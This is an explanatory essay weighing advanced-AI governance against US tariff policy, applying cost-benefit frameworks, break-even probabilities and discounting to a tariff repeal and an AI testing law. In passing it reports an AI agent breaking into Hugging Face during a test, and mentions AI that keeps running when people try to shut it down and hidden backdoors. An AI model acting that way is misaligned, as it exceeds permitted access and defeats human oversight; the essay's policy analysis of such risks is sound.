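# Weighing the governance of advanced AI against near-term economic policy: criteria and methods

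## The choice and the terms used to describe it

Governments and charitable funders have limited money, staff, legislative time and political goodwill, which they divide among policies whose effects appear at very different times. A tariff changes prices within months. Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) may have most of their effect decades from now, if the technology becomes as powerful as its developers expect, or they may have little effect. Weighing the governance of advanced AI against near-term economic policy means asking how much each is worth over the long run, and how a legislature or foundation should then use its next hour or million dollars. Few scholars have made the comparison directly. Philosophers have written about the far future, economists about tariffs and discounting, and policy analysts about decisions under uncertainty, so anyone who wants an answer has to assemble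 it from their work.

In April 2025 President Donald Trump announced the highest US tariffs in nearly a century, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026), and several writers responded that he was focusing on the wrong problem. Verdict's *Fighting the Last (Trade) War* (2025) argued that automation had done as much as cheap foreign labour to shrink American manufacturing employment over half a century, and that AI would speed up the process. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software with human-like intelligence, before 2030. The column concluded that a prudent government would make managing that transition one of its top priorities. It mentioned the fear that people might lose control of AI, but based its argument mainly on the near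 certainty that machines would take over much of the work people do now.

Preston Byrne had started from the same premise a couple of days earlier but reached a very different conclusion. In the Adam Smith Institute's *AI, not Tariffs, is the Future of U.S. Economic Dominance*, he predicted that AI would push labour costs in manufacturing close to zero within years or even months, and that Asian factories would then lose the wage advantage that tariffs exist to offset. He advised the president to drop the tariffs (including any on semiconductors), remove regulation that slows AI companies, and shield developers from lawsuits over what their models produce. He wanted the United States to reach AGI first because he thought the race might have only one winner. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, also judged the tariffs by their effect on AI, telling Fortune (2025)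 that they could be a "massive gift" to China because they discourage investment in technology and may strain alliances.

The same split reappeared in September 2026, when Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, extended a tariff truce and opened a channel for talks on AI. *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (The News International, 2026) reported that analysts thought the channel would matter more in the long term than the truce. Chris Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, urged the two governments to make AI safety a shared priority and stop racing for dominance. Hyams, who used to run the jobs site Indeed, sits on the board of a political action committee that supports AI guardrails. Trump, by contrast, told the United Nations that whoever wins at superintelligence wins, and that the United States was far ahead and would stay there, as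 quoted by the Princeton historian Harold James in *USA und China*.

Trump, Byrne and Hyams all think AI matters enormously, but they want incompatible things done about it. Their agreement about the stakes sharpens the dispute, because if AI will shape the century, a good rule will do a great deal of good and a bad one a great deal of harm. Byrne thinks mandatory testing slows a country down in a race it can lose only once, while Hyams thinks the race itself is the danger. Choosing between them requires a judgment about whether going too fast or arriving second is the larger risk, and agreeing that AI is important doesn't settle that question.

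Some economists refuse to rank AI governance against near-term economic policy. In a commentary in Mint, Glenn Hubbard, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under George W. Bush, and Luke Pardue of the Aspen Economic Strategy Group called guardrails against catastrophe "the bare minimum" and asked policymakers to give equal attention to retraining and supporting displaced workers. In their account, trade with China lowered prices and left the United States better off overall, but Washington neglected the towns that lost factories, and the resulting political backlash continues. They warned that a similar backlash against AI might prevent its promised benefits from arriving. Their argument makes near-term economic policy partly a means to a long-run end, so it is harder to dismiss than an appeal to present needs alone. A commentary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems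 extends the analogy, arguing that AI, like China, offers cheap goods but displaces workers, yet Americans who want tariffs against China welcome AI. It predicts that the societies that cope best with the disruption will do better than whichever gets the technology first.

### Terms

*Near-term economic policy* means measures that people judge mainly by their effects on prices, jobs and output within about ten years. The definition depends on how people judge a measure, not on how long its effects last, which is disputed. When the US government replaced one set of tariffs with another in July 2026, for instance, the Tax Policy Center's *Uncertainty Likely To Continue After New Section 301 Tariffs* estimated the revenue "over the budget window", which in US practice is ordinarily ten years. A *trade measure* is a tariff, quota, export control or trade agreement.

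*AI governance* covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how AI is developed and used. The term does not imply restriction, so Byrne's liability shield counts as much as a licensing regime would. A few AI governance measures, such as export controls on AI chips, are also trade measures.

*Advanced AI* is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, or more. It overlaps with AGI, a term some policy analysts dislike. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, argues that the term has no clear definition and distracts from the questions that should guide policy. A loose threshold is enough for comparing priorities but not for a statute, so legislators have used proxies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers a system if training it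 cost more than $100 million in computing and, where an operator offers it to others, if it earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a rival bill to ban superintelligence that uses capabilities instead, including the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

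The choice of proxy matters. Two members of Congress introduced the kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing, while the break-in began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

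The *long-run future* is the period starting about a century from now. An event that happens sooner can still count as part of it because of its effects. For example, if a catastrophe ended humanity in 2040, no one would be alive in any later century.

Three ideas from economics and decision theory come up often. The *expected value* of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A hypothetical law with a one-in-ten chance of averting a $50 billion loss, and no other effect, has an expected value of $5 billion. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the policy. A temporary 10% surcharge on US imports expired by law on July 24, 2026, so a repeal taking effect on July 23 would have spared importers only about one day of the surcharge. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. For example,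 an hour of floor time spent on a tariff bill is unavailable for an AI bill.

### Totals, margins and actors

People arguing about trade and AI easily confuse different questions. Someone who says that AI matters more than tariffs is usually making a claim about totals, comparing everything at stake in one subject with everything at stake in the other. The analysts who preferred the AI channel to the tariff truce were making a similar claim. Such a claim can be right without settling where an extra unit of effort does more good.

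Additional money can do more good on the subject with less at stake. Suppose subject X has 1,000 units of value at stake and subject Y has 10. Another million dollars of work secures one part in a million of what is at stake on X, or one part in a thousand on Y. The gain is 0.001 units on X and 0.01 on Y, so the money does ten times as much good on Y, although Y has a hundredth as much at stake. The ranking reverses if a million dollars secures more than one part in a hundred thousand of X. The totals alone can't show which ranking holds in practice. This is why the two frameworks that philosophers and funders use, one based on significance, persistence and contingency and the other on importance, tractability and neglectedness, consider more than the size of a problem.

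Even "effort on AI governance" is too coarse a unit. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that by mid-September 2026 eleven bills from a bipartisan AI package had cleared a House committee but none had reached the floor. Drafting a twelfth bill would probably have added little, while helping one of the eleven get a vote might have added a good deal.

What a particular actor should do is a separate question, because actors differ in their powers. For example, Trump would almost certainly veto a law curbing his tariff powers, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 midterm elections. If every member votes, that leaves them about 31 votes short in the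 House and 11 short in the Senate. Democrats also disagree on which tariffs to repeal (Bloomberg, *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?*, The Straits Times). The president doesn't need those votes, because he directs the Office of the US Trade Representative, which sets the duties. A trade ministry is bound by its legal remit, so it cannot switch to testing AI models even if someone shows that AI matters more. A foundation cannot repeal tariffs, but it can pay for research or train auditors.

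Voters have the bluntest instrument. In exit polls two-thirds of them told pollsters that tariffs had hurt the national economy, and more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Each had to express both opinions by picking the same candidate. (Data centres raise electricity bills and local tempers, so the second figure is weak evidence of concern about the long-run future.)

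### Two packages

As of early December 2026, US importers pay duties of 10% or 12.5% on many goods from about 60 economies. The Trade Representative has proposed higher rates for 14 trading partners and will hold hearings in January 2027, but the proposal has no effective date, as lawyers stress in Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026). No comprehensive federal law governs AI companies. The accord that their chief executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary, and lawmakers have not settled on the core of a bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Meanwhile, states are writing their own rules, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

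The comparison uses two packages specific enough to calculate with. Under **package A**, the government repeals a tariff schedule. The natural model is the duties that took effect in July 2026 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the Trade Representative respond to foreign practices that burden American commerce. Goods from Mexico, Canada, India and Britain face an extra 10%, and those from China, Vietnam and most other countries an extra 12.5%. For the European Union, Japan and a few others, the new duty only brings the total, including the ordinary duty, up to a cap. In Lanka Business Online's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls to 7.4% on Latest Tariffs* (2026), the credit-rating agency Fitch estimates that all US tariffs now average 7.4% of the value of imports. The average would be 8.4% if importers still bought what they bought in 2024, but they have shifted away from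 Chinese goods and towards electronics, which are mostly exempt.

It is hard to say how much package A would change. Section 301 duties lapse after four years unless the government renews them, so a repeal may only end them sooner. The government may also replace the repealed tariffs with new ones under another statute. When the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, he turned to a second statute, and when that authority ran out in July, he turned to Section 301. What the country gives up by repealing the tariffs also depends on their purpose. Veronique de Rugy, an economist at the Mercatus Center, points out in the Los Angeles Times that officials want them for bargaining leverage, revenue and protection at once. Leverage requires tariffs that the government will trade away, revenue requires imports to continue, and protection requires imports to stop.

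Under **package B**, the government sets up independent testing and incident reporting for the most capable AI systems. Its closest counterpart is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

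Under an earlier draft, licensed auditors would visit every six months with full access to company records, staff and systems, and fines would run up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not test what its models can do. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants the National Security Agency to do that testing before release, on the ground that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. Package B assumes testing of the models themselves, by people who do not answer to the developer. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a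 separate bill that offers a template for incidents, in which developers report to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering dangerous activity. Package B leaves out shutdown orders, bans on superintelligence and any override of state law, each of which would need its own defence.

Package A is far larger than package B in budget terms. Under package A, the Treasury would forgo the revenue from the July tariffs, which the Tax Policy Center expects to be $581 billion over the budget window, or about $58 billion a year. The draft AI bill would authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre that evaluates AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The ratio is nearly 600 to one, but it is only illustrative, because most of the lost tariff revenue would stay with American importers and consumers,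 and AI companies would bear much of the cost of package B. With sums this unequal, the packages compete for committee time, floor votes and a president's signature far more than for money.

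## Criteria for comparing policies by their long-run value

Repealing a tariff might add a little to output for a couple of decades. A law on AI testing might slightly lower the chance of a loss that lasts a century. Comparing them requires a common scale, and *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) offers one. It multiplies how much good a state of affairs does per year by how long it lasts, and then by the share of that time that depends on the decision under review.

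### Significance, persistence and contingency

Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, illustrates significance, persistence and contingency with spending choices open to the city of Oslo. Free flu vaccines and snow sculptures in the parks both matter for one winter, but the vaccines probably do more good in that time, so they have greater significance. Stone sculptures would be less pretty than snow ones but would still be standing in spring, so they have greater persistence. Contingency depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the city was going to buy the vaccines next month anyway, buying them today adds only a month of protection.

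The formal version starts with a feature of the world, meaning any state of affairs that adds or subtracts value, and an event that affects it. Let V be the total value the feature contributes if the event happens, and T the time it lasts. ΔV and ΔT are the differences the event makes to each. MacAskill and his co-authors then define:

- significance: Sig = ΔV/ΔT
- persistence: Per = T
- contingency: Con = ΔT/T

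Multiplying the three parts cancels everything except ΔV, the value the event adds. The formula is true by definition, so it is useful only if people find the parts easier to estimate than ΔV itself.

In the worked example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. The event makes the feature present in all four periods instead of only periods 2 and 3. Persistence is therefore 4, and contingency is 1/2 because two of the four periods depend on the event. Those two periods contribute 1 and 8 units, so significance is their average, 9/2. The product is 4 × 1/2 × 9/2 = 9, the same as adding 1 and 8 directly.

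Significance here is the average over the *extra* periods, which differs from both the average without the event (3) and the average with it (15/4). This is slightly awkward, since most people would expect a thing's yearly value not to depend on what would have happened without it. Significance is also undefined when an event improves a feature without making it last longer. For example, cutting a duty from 12.5% to 10% needn't change how long the duty lasts, and if it doesn't, ΔT is zero.

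An alternative version in the same paper avoids both problems. Significance becomes V/T, the average value per period with the event, and contingency becomes ΔV/V, the share of the value that depends on the event. In the four-period example, the product is 15/4 × 4 × 9/15, which is again 9. But contingency now includes changes in quality as well as in duration, which makes it harder to estimate.

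MacAskill and colleagues warn that an analyst who is uncertain about significance, persistence and contingency can't just multiply their averages, because the expectation of a product usually differs from the product of the expectations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra year without a tariff adds 0.3% of GDP, and that two futures are equally likely. In one, the repeal lasts 38 years, but a later government would have repealed the tariff soon anyway, so contingency is only 0.1. In the other, the repeal lasts two years and contingency is 0.9. Average persistence is 20 years and average contingency is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives a gain of 3% of one year's GDP, but the true expected gain is 0.84%. If the contingencies are swapped, so that the longer repeal has the higher contingency, the true expected gain is 5.16%, even though the averages are the same.

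The low case may be more realistic, since a reform popular enough to last for decades is often one that somebody else would have passed. The paper's remedy is to take expectations before dividing, so that contingency is the expected extra duration divided by the expected total duration. In the low case that is 2.8 years out of 20, or 0.14, and the product is correct.

They also suggest treating the probability that the feature exists at all as a fourth factor, which suits cases such as human survival, where a policy mainly changes the odds. For a small change in effort, the change in expected value is then significance × persistence × probability × contingency. Significance and persistence now describe the feature if it comes about, and contingency is the sum of the proportional changes in the other three factors. (An earlier version of the paper left the probability out of this equation,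 until a reader, Amane Watahiki, pointed out the mistake.)

### A break-even probability

The calculation for the two packages uses only invented numbers. It is meant to show how the formulas work and which numbers matter to the result.

For package A, the tariff repeal, the feature is "imports free of the July 2026 duties". It can't be the tariff itself, because a complete repeal would give the tariff a duration of zero, and calculating contingency requires dividing by the duration. If freedom from the duties adds 0.3% of GDP a year, lasts 20 years, and is due to the repeal for half of that time, the gain is 0.3% × 20 × 0.5, or 3% of one year's GDP.

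Valuing package B, the testing and reporting law, requires the version with a separate probability. Suppose there is some chance that advanced AI causes a loss of 10% of GDP a year for 100 years, which adds up to ten years' GDP. If the law cuts that chance by p, its expected benefit is 10p years' GDP. The two packages are equal in value when 10p = 0.03, or p = 0.003, which is 0.3 percentage points. Package B is worth more if the law cuts the chance by more than that.

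Written out in full, the break-even value is

p = (annual gain × persistence × contingency of A) ÷ (annual loss × duration of the loss).

Doubling any input for package A doubles the ratio of A's value to B's, and doubling either input for package B halves it. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | With a lower value, break-even p is | With a higher value, break-even p is |
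|---|---|---|---|
| Annual gain from A | 0.3% of GDP | 0.1 points (at 0.1%) | 1 point (at 1%) |
| Persistence of A | 20 years | 0.075 points (at 5 years) | 0.75 points (at 50 years) |
| Contingency of A | 0.5 | 0.06 points (at 0.1) | 0.6 points (at 1) |
| Annual loss that B guards against | 10% of GDP | 3 points (at 1%) | 0.1 points (at 30%) |
| Duration of that loss | 100 years | 3 points (at 10 years) | 0.03 points (at 1,000 years) |

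Some of these inputs can be based on facts. If the July duties would have lapsed in mid-2030, at the end of their four-year term, repealing them at the start of 2027 accounts for only three and a half of the 20 duty-free years. Contingency then falls to 0.175, the gain to about 1% of a year's GDP, and the break-even to about 0.1 points. The 20-year figure is only a placeholder for an empirical estimate of how long trade measures and their effects last.

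The formula uses only the reduction in risk, but the size of the original risk strongly affects how believable a given reduction is. If the chance of the loss is 1%, package B has to remove 30% of that risk to reduce it by 0.3 percentage points, whereas if the chance is 20%, it has to remove only 1.5%. For the same reduction, people who think AI is very dangerous therefore need to assume that the law removes a much smaller share of the risk than people who think AI is fairly safe do.

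The value of p also depends on the chances that testers find a dangerous capability before it does harm, that somebody acts on what they find, and that the company would not have fixed the problem anyway. If each of those chances is one in three and the risk of the loss is 10%, the law cuts the risk by about 0.37 points, just over the break-even. If each is one in four, the cut is about 0.16 points and package A is the better choice.

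The calculation counts every year's GDP equally. Discounting would raise the break-even, because most of the loss that package B guards against comes later than the gain from package A. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running package B, and it counts only economic harm, so it does not cover a catastrophe that kills people.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The break-even sum compares two whole proposals as if each were certain to pass. A legislator or funder usually decides something smaller, such as how to use the next hour or the next grant. The standard tool for such decisions is the ITN framework (importance, tractability, neglectedness), which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2014 for choosing among areas of American policy.

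Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* uses three criteria: importance, the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large victory; tractability, the prospect of winning one; and crowdedness, how much of the existing advocacy pushes for similar goals. He looked for causes that stood out on one criterion and did reasonably well on the others, without combining them in a formula, and he thought his team could judge all three only roughly. The framework doesn't automatically favour exotic risks over economics. *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, from Coefficient Giving, the funder that grew out of this work, discussed macroeconomic policy under the heading of outstanding importance.

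Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford, supplied the formula in a 2016 talk, *Prospecting for Gold*. Stripped down, it is

value of extra effort = (value per unit of progress) × (progress per unit of effort).

The first factor on the right-hand side of the equation is importance, which SPC can help estimate. An analyst multiplies significance, persistence and contingency for each feature of the world that progress would change, then adds up the results. Cotton-Barratt then split progress per unit of effort into two factors. Tractability is the progress that comes from a given *percentage* increase in effort, and uncrowdedness (his name for neglectedness) is one divided by the effort already going in. Adding one person to a problem is a 2% increase if 50 people already work on it, but a 0.02% increase if 5,000 do.

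A problem's neglectedness raises the value of extra work on it only when returns diminish. Suppose progress grows with the logarithm of effort, so that each doubling of the staff brings the same amount of progress. An extra person then achieves about ten times as much in a team of 10 as in a team of 100. If progress is instead proportional to effort, as it might be when clerks process identical forms, the hundredth clerk adds as much as the tenth, and the number of people already working on a problem has no bearing on the value of joining them. The formula still gives the right answer in this case, but only because measured tractability rises with the size of the team and exactly cancels the fall in neglectedness.

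Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *The law of logarithmic returns* that returns should be roughly logarithmic in fields made up of many different one-off problems, and he counted lobbying for policy changes among these fields. Returns diminish because people do the easy things first. As he remarked in the 2016 talk, the first book on superintelligence mattered much more than the 101st will.

Passing a single bill is an example of what *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls "clustered value problems", where almost none of the value arrives until the last piece is in place. When a majority in the House of Representatives is 218, winning 217 votes produces no law and mostly no benefit. It therefore makes little sense to multiply the value of an average percentage point of progress by the neglect of the field. It is better to multiply the value of passing the bill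 by the change in its chance of passing. This product may be highest when a great many people have already worked on the bill.

MacAskill and colleagues define *leverage* as how easy progress is now compared with the average over the whole problem. If a problem needs 1,000 staff-years, the average staff-year solves 0.1% of it. If the next one would solve 0.4%, leverage is 4, regardless of how many people have already worked on the problem. The eleven AI bills waiting for a floor vote in September 2026 were hardly neglected, but an hour spent scheduling one of them may have had high leverage.

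An extra hour of work can be worth more on the subject with less at stake, as with subjects X and Y earlier, and the better choice depends on who is doing the work. Suppose that package A is worth 3% of a year's GDP, as before, and that package B cuts the risk by 1.5 points and is worth 15%. An adviser to the US Trade Representative could raise the chance of package A by one in 100,000 by spending an hour on tariff repeal. Spending it on the AI law would raise the chance of package B by only one in a million, because nobody on that committee knows her. Her hour is worth about nine seconds of national output if she spends it on tariffs and about five if she spends it on AI, so she should work on tariffs. A committee aide with the opposite contacts should work on AI, even if the two of them agree about every number except their own influence.

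### How crowded the two subjects are

Public budgets give some idea of how much work each subject already gets. In fiscal year 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) had $88 million and funding for 274 full-time staff, according to USTR's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (2026). The US International Trade Commission (USITC), which investigates trade complaints, had $122 million in fiscal year 2026 and employed 433 people in fiscal year 2025, according to USITC's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification Executive Summary*.

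The nearest equivalent for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI systems. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding for the same year at about $15 million, of which $10 million came from Congress and the rest from a loan. The president asked for $27 million for the following year. IFP, which wants Congress to spend more, estimates that the office would need $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned it.

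The two trade agencies together therefore had about 14 times as much money as CAISI, and the Trade Representative's office alone had about six times as much. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally tractable, an extra dollar would do more good on AI governance unless a unit of progress on trade were worth at least six times as much as a unit of progress on AI governance, or 14 times if both trade agencies are counted. A simple comparison of neglectedness can show little more than this, and there are good reasons not to rely on it.

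The ratio depends on which budgets the analyst counts. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money, says that CAISI's $10 million was part of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Trade Representative's $88 million is only 1.6 times that larger figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security could be counted on either side, because it runs export controls, including those on AI chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Enforcement Gets Funding Boost in President's Proposed Budget* reports that the president's budget would give the bureau more than $200 million extra. None of these figures includes the safety staff at AI companies, foreign institutes or state legislatures.

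People in the trade agencies may also be working against the policy in question, and Karnofsky's definition of crowdedness includes only effort towards similar goals. The Trade Representative's office asked for 27 more staff, including tariff experts to carry out the president's "reciprocal tariff agenda". Those people would be working against a repeal of the July duties, so trade policy as a whole can be crowded while package A has few supporters in government.

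IFP's own account of CAISI also complicates the case for AI. IFP says that work on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack could absorb many more staff before returns diminished. If that is right, returns in that part of the field are close to constant for now, and CAISI's small budget isn't in itself a reason to expect unusually large gains from the next dollar. That expectation would have to rest on the work being valuable and the extra money getting it done.

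### Where the criteria mislead

Double counting is an easy mistake to make. Karnofsky noticed that his criteria overlap, because gaps in existing efforts make a cause less crowded and also improve a newcomer's chance of success. An analyst who raises AI governance's score for neglect, then raises it again for tractability because so much easy work remains, has counted one fact twice. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, addresses this by defining each factor as a ratio, so that the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra person or dollar.

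*Against neglectedness* replies that a formula whose middle terms cancel is just another way of writing "good done per dollar", and that any quantity could be inserted and cancelled in the same way. The algebra is correct, and it means that anyone who can directly estimate what a million dollars would buy should do that instead of estimating the factors. But often nobody can, whereas the size of a problem and the number of people working on it can at least be looked up. The essay's stronger objection is that tractability in the 80,000 Hours sense is undefined for the most neglected problems, those nobody has worked on, because any effort at all is an infinite percentage increase.

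Using SPC can also lead to double counting. The p in the break-even sum already measures how much lower the risk is with the law than without it. If Congress might have passed a similar law anyway, p already reflects that, and multiplying by a further contingency of 0.5 would halve the benefit a second time for the same reason.

How broadly a problem is defined can also decide its ranking. As 80,000 Hours points out, a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to rank above a broad one, which is why malaria looks more pressing than global health. Similarly, testing the five most capable models will usually rank above all of trade policy, and ending the duty on one vital medicine may well rank above AI governance as a whole. A fair comparison sets one specific measure against another, so packages A and B are both specific.

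The same charity notes that neglect is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons. If well-informed funders have looked at a field and left it because the work achieves nothing, its neglect counts against it. AI governance is plausibly neglected because future people don't vote or lobby, which would be a bad reason, but another reasonable explanation is that nobody yet knows what to do.

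The break-even of 0.3 points is less precise than it looks. If every input in the table takes the value that most favours package B, the law needs to cut the risk by only one part in 600,000. If every input takes the value that most favours package A, the required cut is 500 percentage points, which is impossible, so package B could never catch up. Neither extreme is believable, but both can be reached without changing any input by more than a factor of ten. The ITN scores have the same weakness. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, so an error of two points on each of three factors can make the answer wrong by a factor of 1,000. The charity calls its converted totals "extremely approximate" and recommends using the scores only to compare problems. MacAskill and his co-authors defend rough estimates because some events differ in value by many orders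 of magnitude. That defence works for comparing a tariff with human extinction, but not for comparing two policies whose estimated values are within a factor of ten of each other.

A comparison of policies can depend heavily on the exchange rate between different kinds of good. In one table, 80,000 Hours treats a 0.001% reduction in the risk of extinction as equivalent to raising world output by $100 billion a year. A reader who accepts that rate has settled most of the argument between trade and AI before examining any policy. 80,000 Hours says that such trade-offs are extremely uncertain and depend on values, and that some people don't think economic growth is good at all.

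Adding up the values of features assumes that those values are separate, and MacAskill and colleagues admit that such features may be hard to find. In Package B, for example, suppose incident reports are worthless unless independent testers can follow them up, and tests are worthless unless reports show what to look for. Together they are worth 10 units. Removing either one loses all 10, so an analyst who values each part by the loss from removing it gets a total of 20. The packages may also interact. Trump and Xi extended their tariff truce and opened their AI channel at the same summit, and if a new trade war would close the channel, some of the value of AI diplomacy belongs to trade policy. Hubbard and Pardue's warning about a backlash from displaced workers describes a similar interaction.

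Finally, the formulas scale the harm from a bad policy by its persistence and contingency, just as they scale the benefit from a good one. Suppose that package B, besides cutting the risk, protects established AI companies from new competitors, which costs 0.1% of GDP a year for 50 years with a contingency of 0.8. The cost is 4% of a year's GDP, which is more than the gain from package A, and the break-even p rises from 0.3 points to 0.7.

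The law might increase the risk instead of reducing it. Preston Byrne, who fears losing the race to AGI, would expect mandatory testing to raise the chance of a bad century. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the law cuts the risk by one point and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by one point. The law is more likely to help than to harm, and a one-point cut is more than three times the break-even. But the expected cut is only 0.2 points, which is below the break-even, so package A is the better choice. If legislators could reverse a failing law soon enough to halve the harm, the expected cut would be 0.4 points, and package B would be better.

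## Discounting and the weight given to future people

The break-even of 0.3 points depends on valuing a dollar lost in 2120 the same as a dollar gained in 2027. Most governments would reject that, since they mark down later costs and benefits by a yearly percentage, the *discount rate*. Over a century, small differences in the rate have enormous effects: $1,000 due in 100 years is worth $138 today at 2% a year, but $1.15 at 7%.

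### The Ramsey formula

Economists often derive the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who worked out the underlying theory in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The term η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does twice as much good for someone with half the income, and if η is 1.25, it does about 2.4 times as much. Multiplying η by g gives the yearly fall in the value of extra money. The last term, δ (delta), is *pure time preference*, which reduces the value of a benefit just because it comes later.

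Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, supply current values for Britain. The Treasury had commissioned the two economists to review the rate it uses to appraise public projects. They recommend a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1.25 and growth of 1.5% a year, which together give just under 2.4%. (They then adjust for disasters and for the riskiness of projects.)

On those values, most of the discounting over a century comes from growth. Consumption per person grows about 4.4-fold in 100 years, so an extra pound then does less than a sixth as much good as one now. Pure time preference (δ) reduces the remaining value by a further 39%. The objection that discounting slights future people applies to δ, which accounts for the smaller part of the discounting.

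### Richer, absent or less important

The formula combines several reasons for discounting, and they deserve separate treatment because some are predictions and one is a moral claim.

The prediction that future people will be richer may be wrong. If consumption per person fell by 1% a year, the same values of δ and η would give a discount rate of −0.75%, and a benefit would count for more the later it came. Advanced AI makes g unusually hard to predict. It might speed up growth, which would justify a high rate, or cause a collapse, which would justify a negative one. Freeman and Groom say that a project large enough to change the economy's growth rate needs its own analysis of who gains and loses, because no standard rate suits it.

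Future people may also never exist. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, set δ at 0.1% a year for this reason alone, which implies a chance of nearly 10% that humanity ends within a century. This approach is sensible for valuing a bridge, whose benefits end if humanity does, but it works badly for a policy that might prevent extinction. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and halving the risk would raise that to 2,000. An analyst who leaves the risk in the discount rate treats it as fixed and misses the policy's main benefit. Freeman and Groom, in a passage on the environment, say that analysts handle irreversible outcomes such as extinction or lock-in better with *real options* methods, which put a value on keeping choices open.

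The moral claim is that a person's wellbeing matters less because that person lives later. Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Derek Parfit made the fullest case against it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a century later. The cut hurts as much as it would have hurt a child the next day, and the delay seems no better an excuse than distance would be. Parfit argued that time is a proxy for other things, such as uncertainty or wealth, and that people should count those things directly. Discounting for time itself also gives extreme results over long periods. At a δ of 2% a year, one death today counts as much as about 20,000 deaths 500 years from now.

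People prefer to have good things sooner, but that doesn't show that one generation may put its own small pleasures ahead of another generation's large ones. The economist Matthew Taylor starts from this preference in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, noting that children count down the days to their birthdays. But a child who wants her birthday sooner is choosing between two dates in her own life, not between her own pleasure and someone else's.

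A better defence of δ appeals to special duties. Parents may put their own children first, and many people think a government owes more to its citizens than to strangers. If so, it may owe more to living citizens than to unborn ones. Parfit accepted part of this, but thought the discount should level off, since nobody has much closer ties to people in 500 years than to people in 600. He also thought special duties don't excuse grave harm. A state may build hospitals for its own people first, but it may not dump poison on its neighbours. How this applies to AI is debatable, because a government that fails to test AI models is failing to prevent a harm that someone else would cause, rather than causing it.

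Kenneth Arrow also worried, in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), that if later people count equally and investment is productive, the present generation should give up nearly everything for them. Suppose that every pound invested earns a constant return r, and that people save a share s of their income, so that growth is g = sr. With δ at zero, the formula becomes r = ηsr, so s = 1/η. At an η of 1.25, each generation should save 80% of its income. Arrow concluded that people may give some extra weight to themselves.

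As a defence of official rates, this argument needs too large a δ. If the return is 5% and η is 1.25, bringing the saving rate down to 20% takes a δ of 3.75%, more than seven times the British figure. The problem is less severe if returns diminish as capital builds up. Parfit would have said that if morality asks too much of us, we should limit the sacrifice it can ask, without pretending that later pain hurts less. That seems right, and it means that Arrow's worry has little bearing on package B, the AI testing law. Even if the law's total cost were many times the $100 million a year in the draft bill, nobody would have to save 80% of their income to pay for it.

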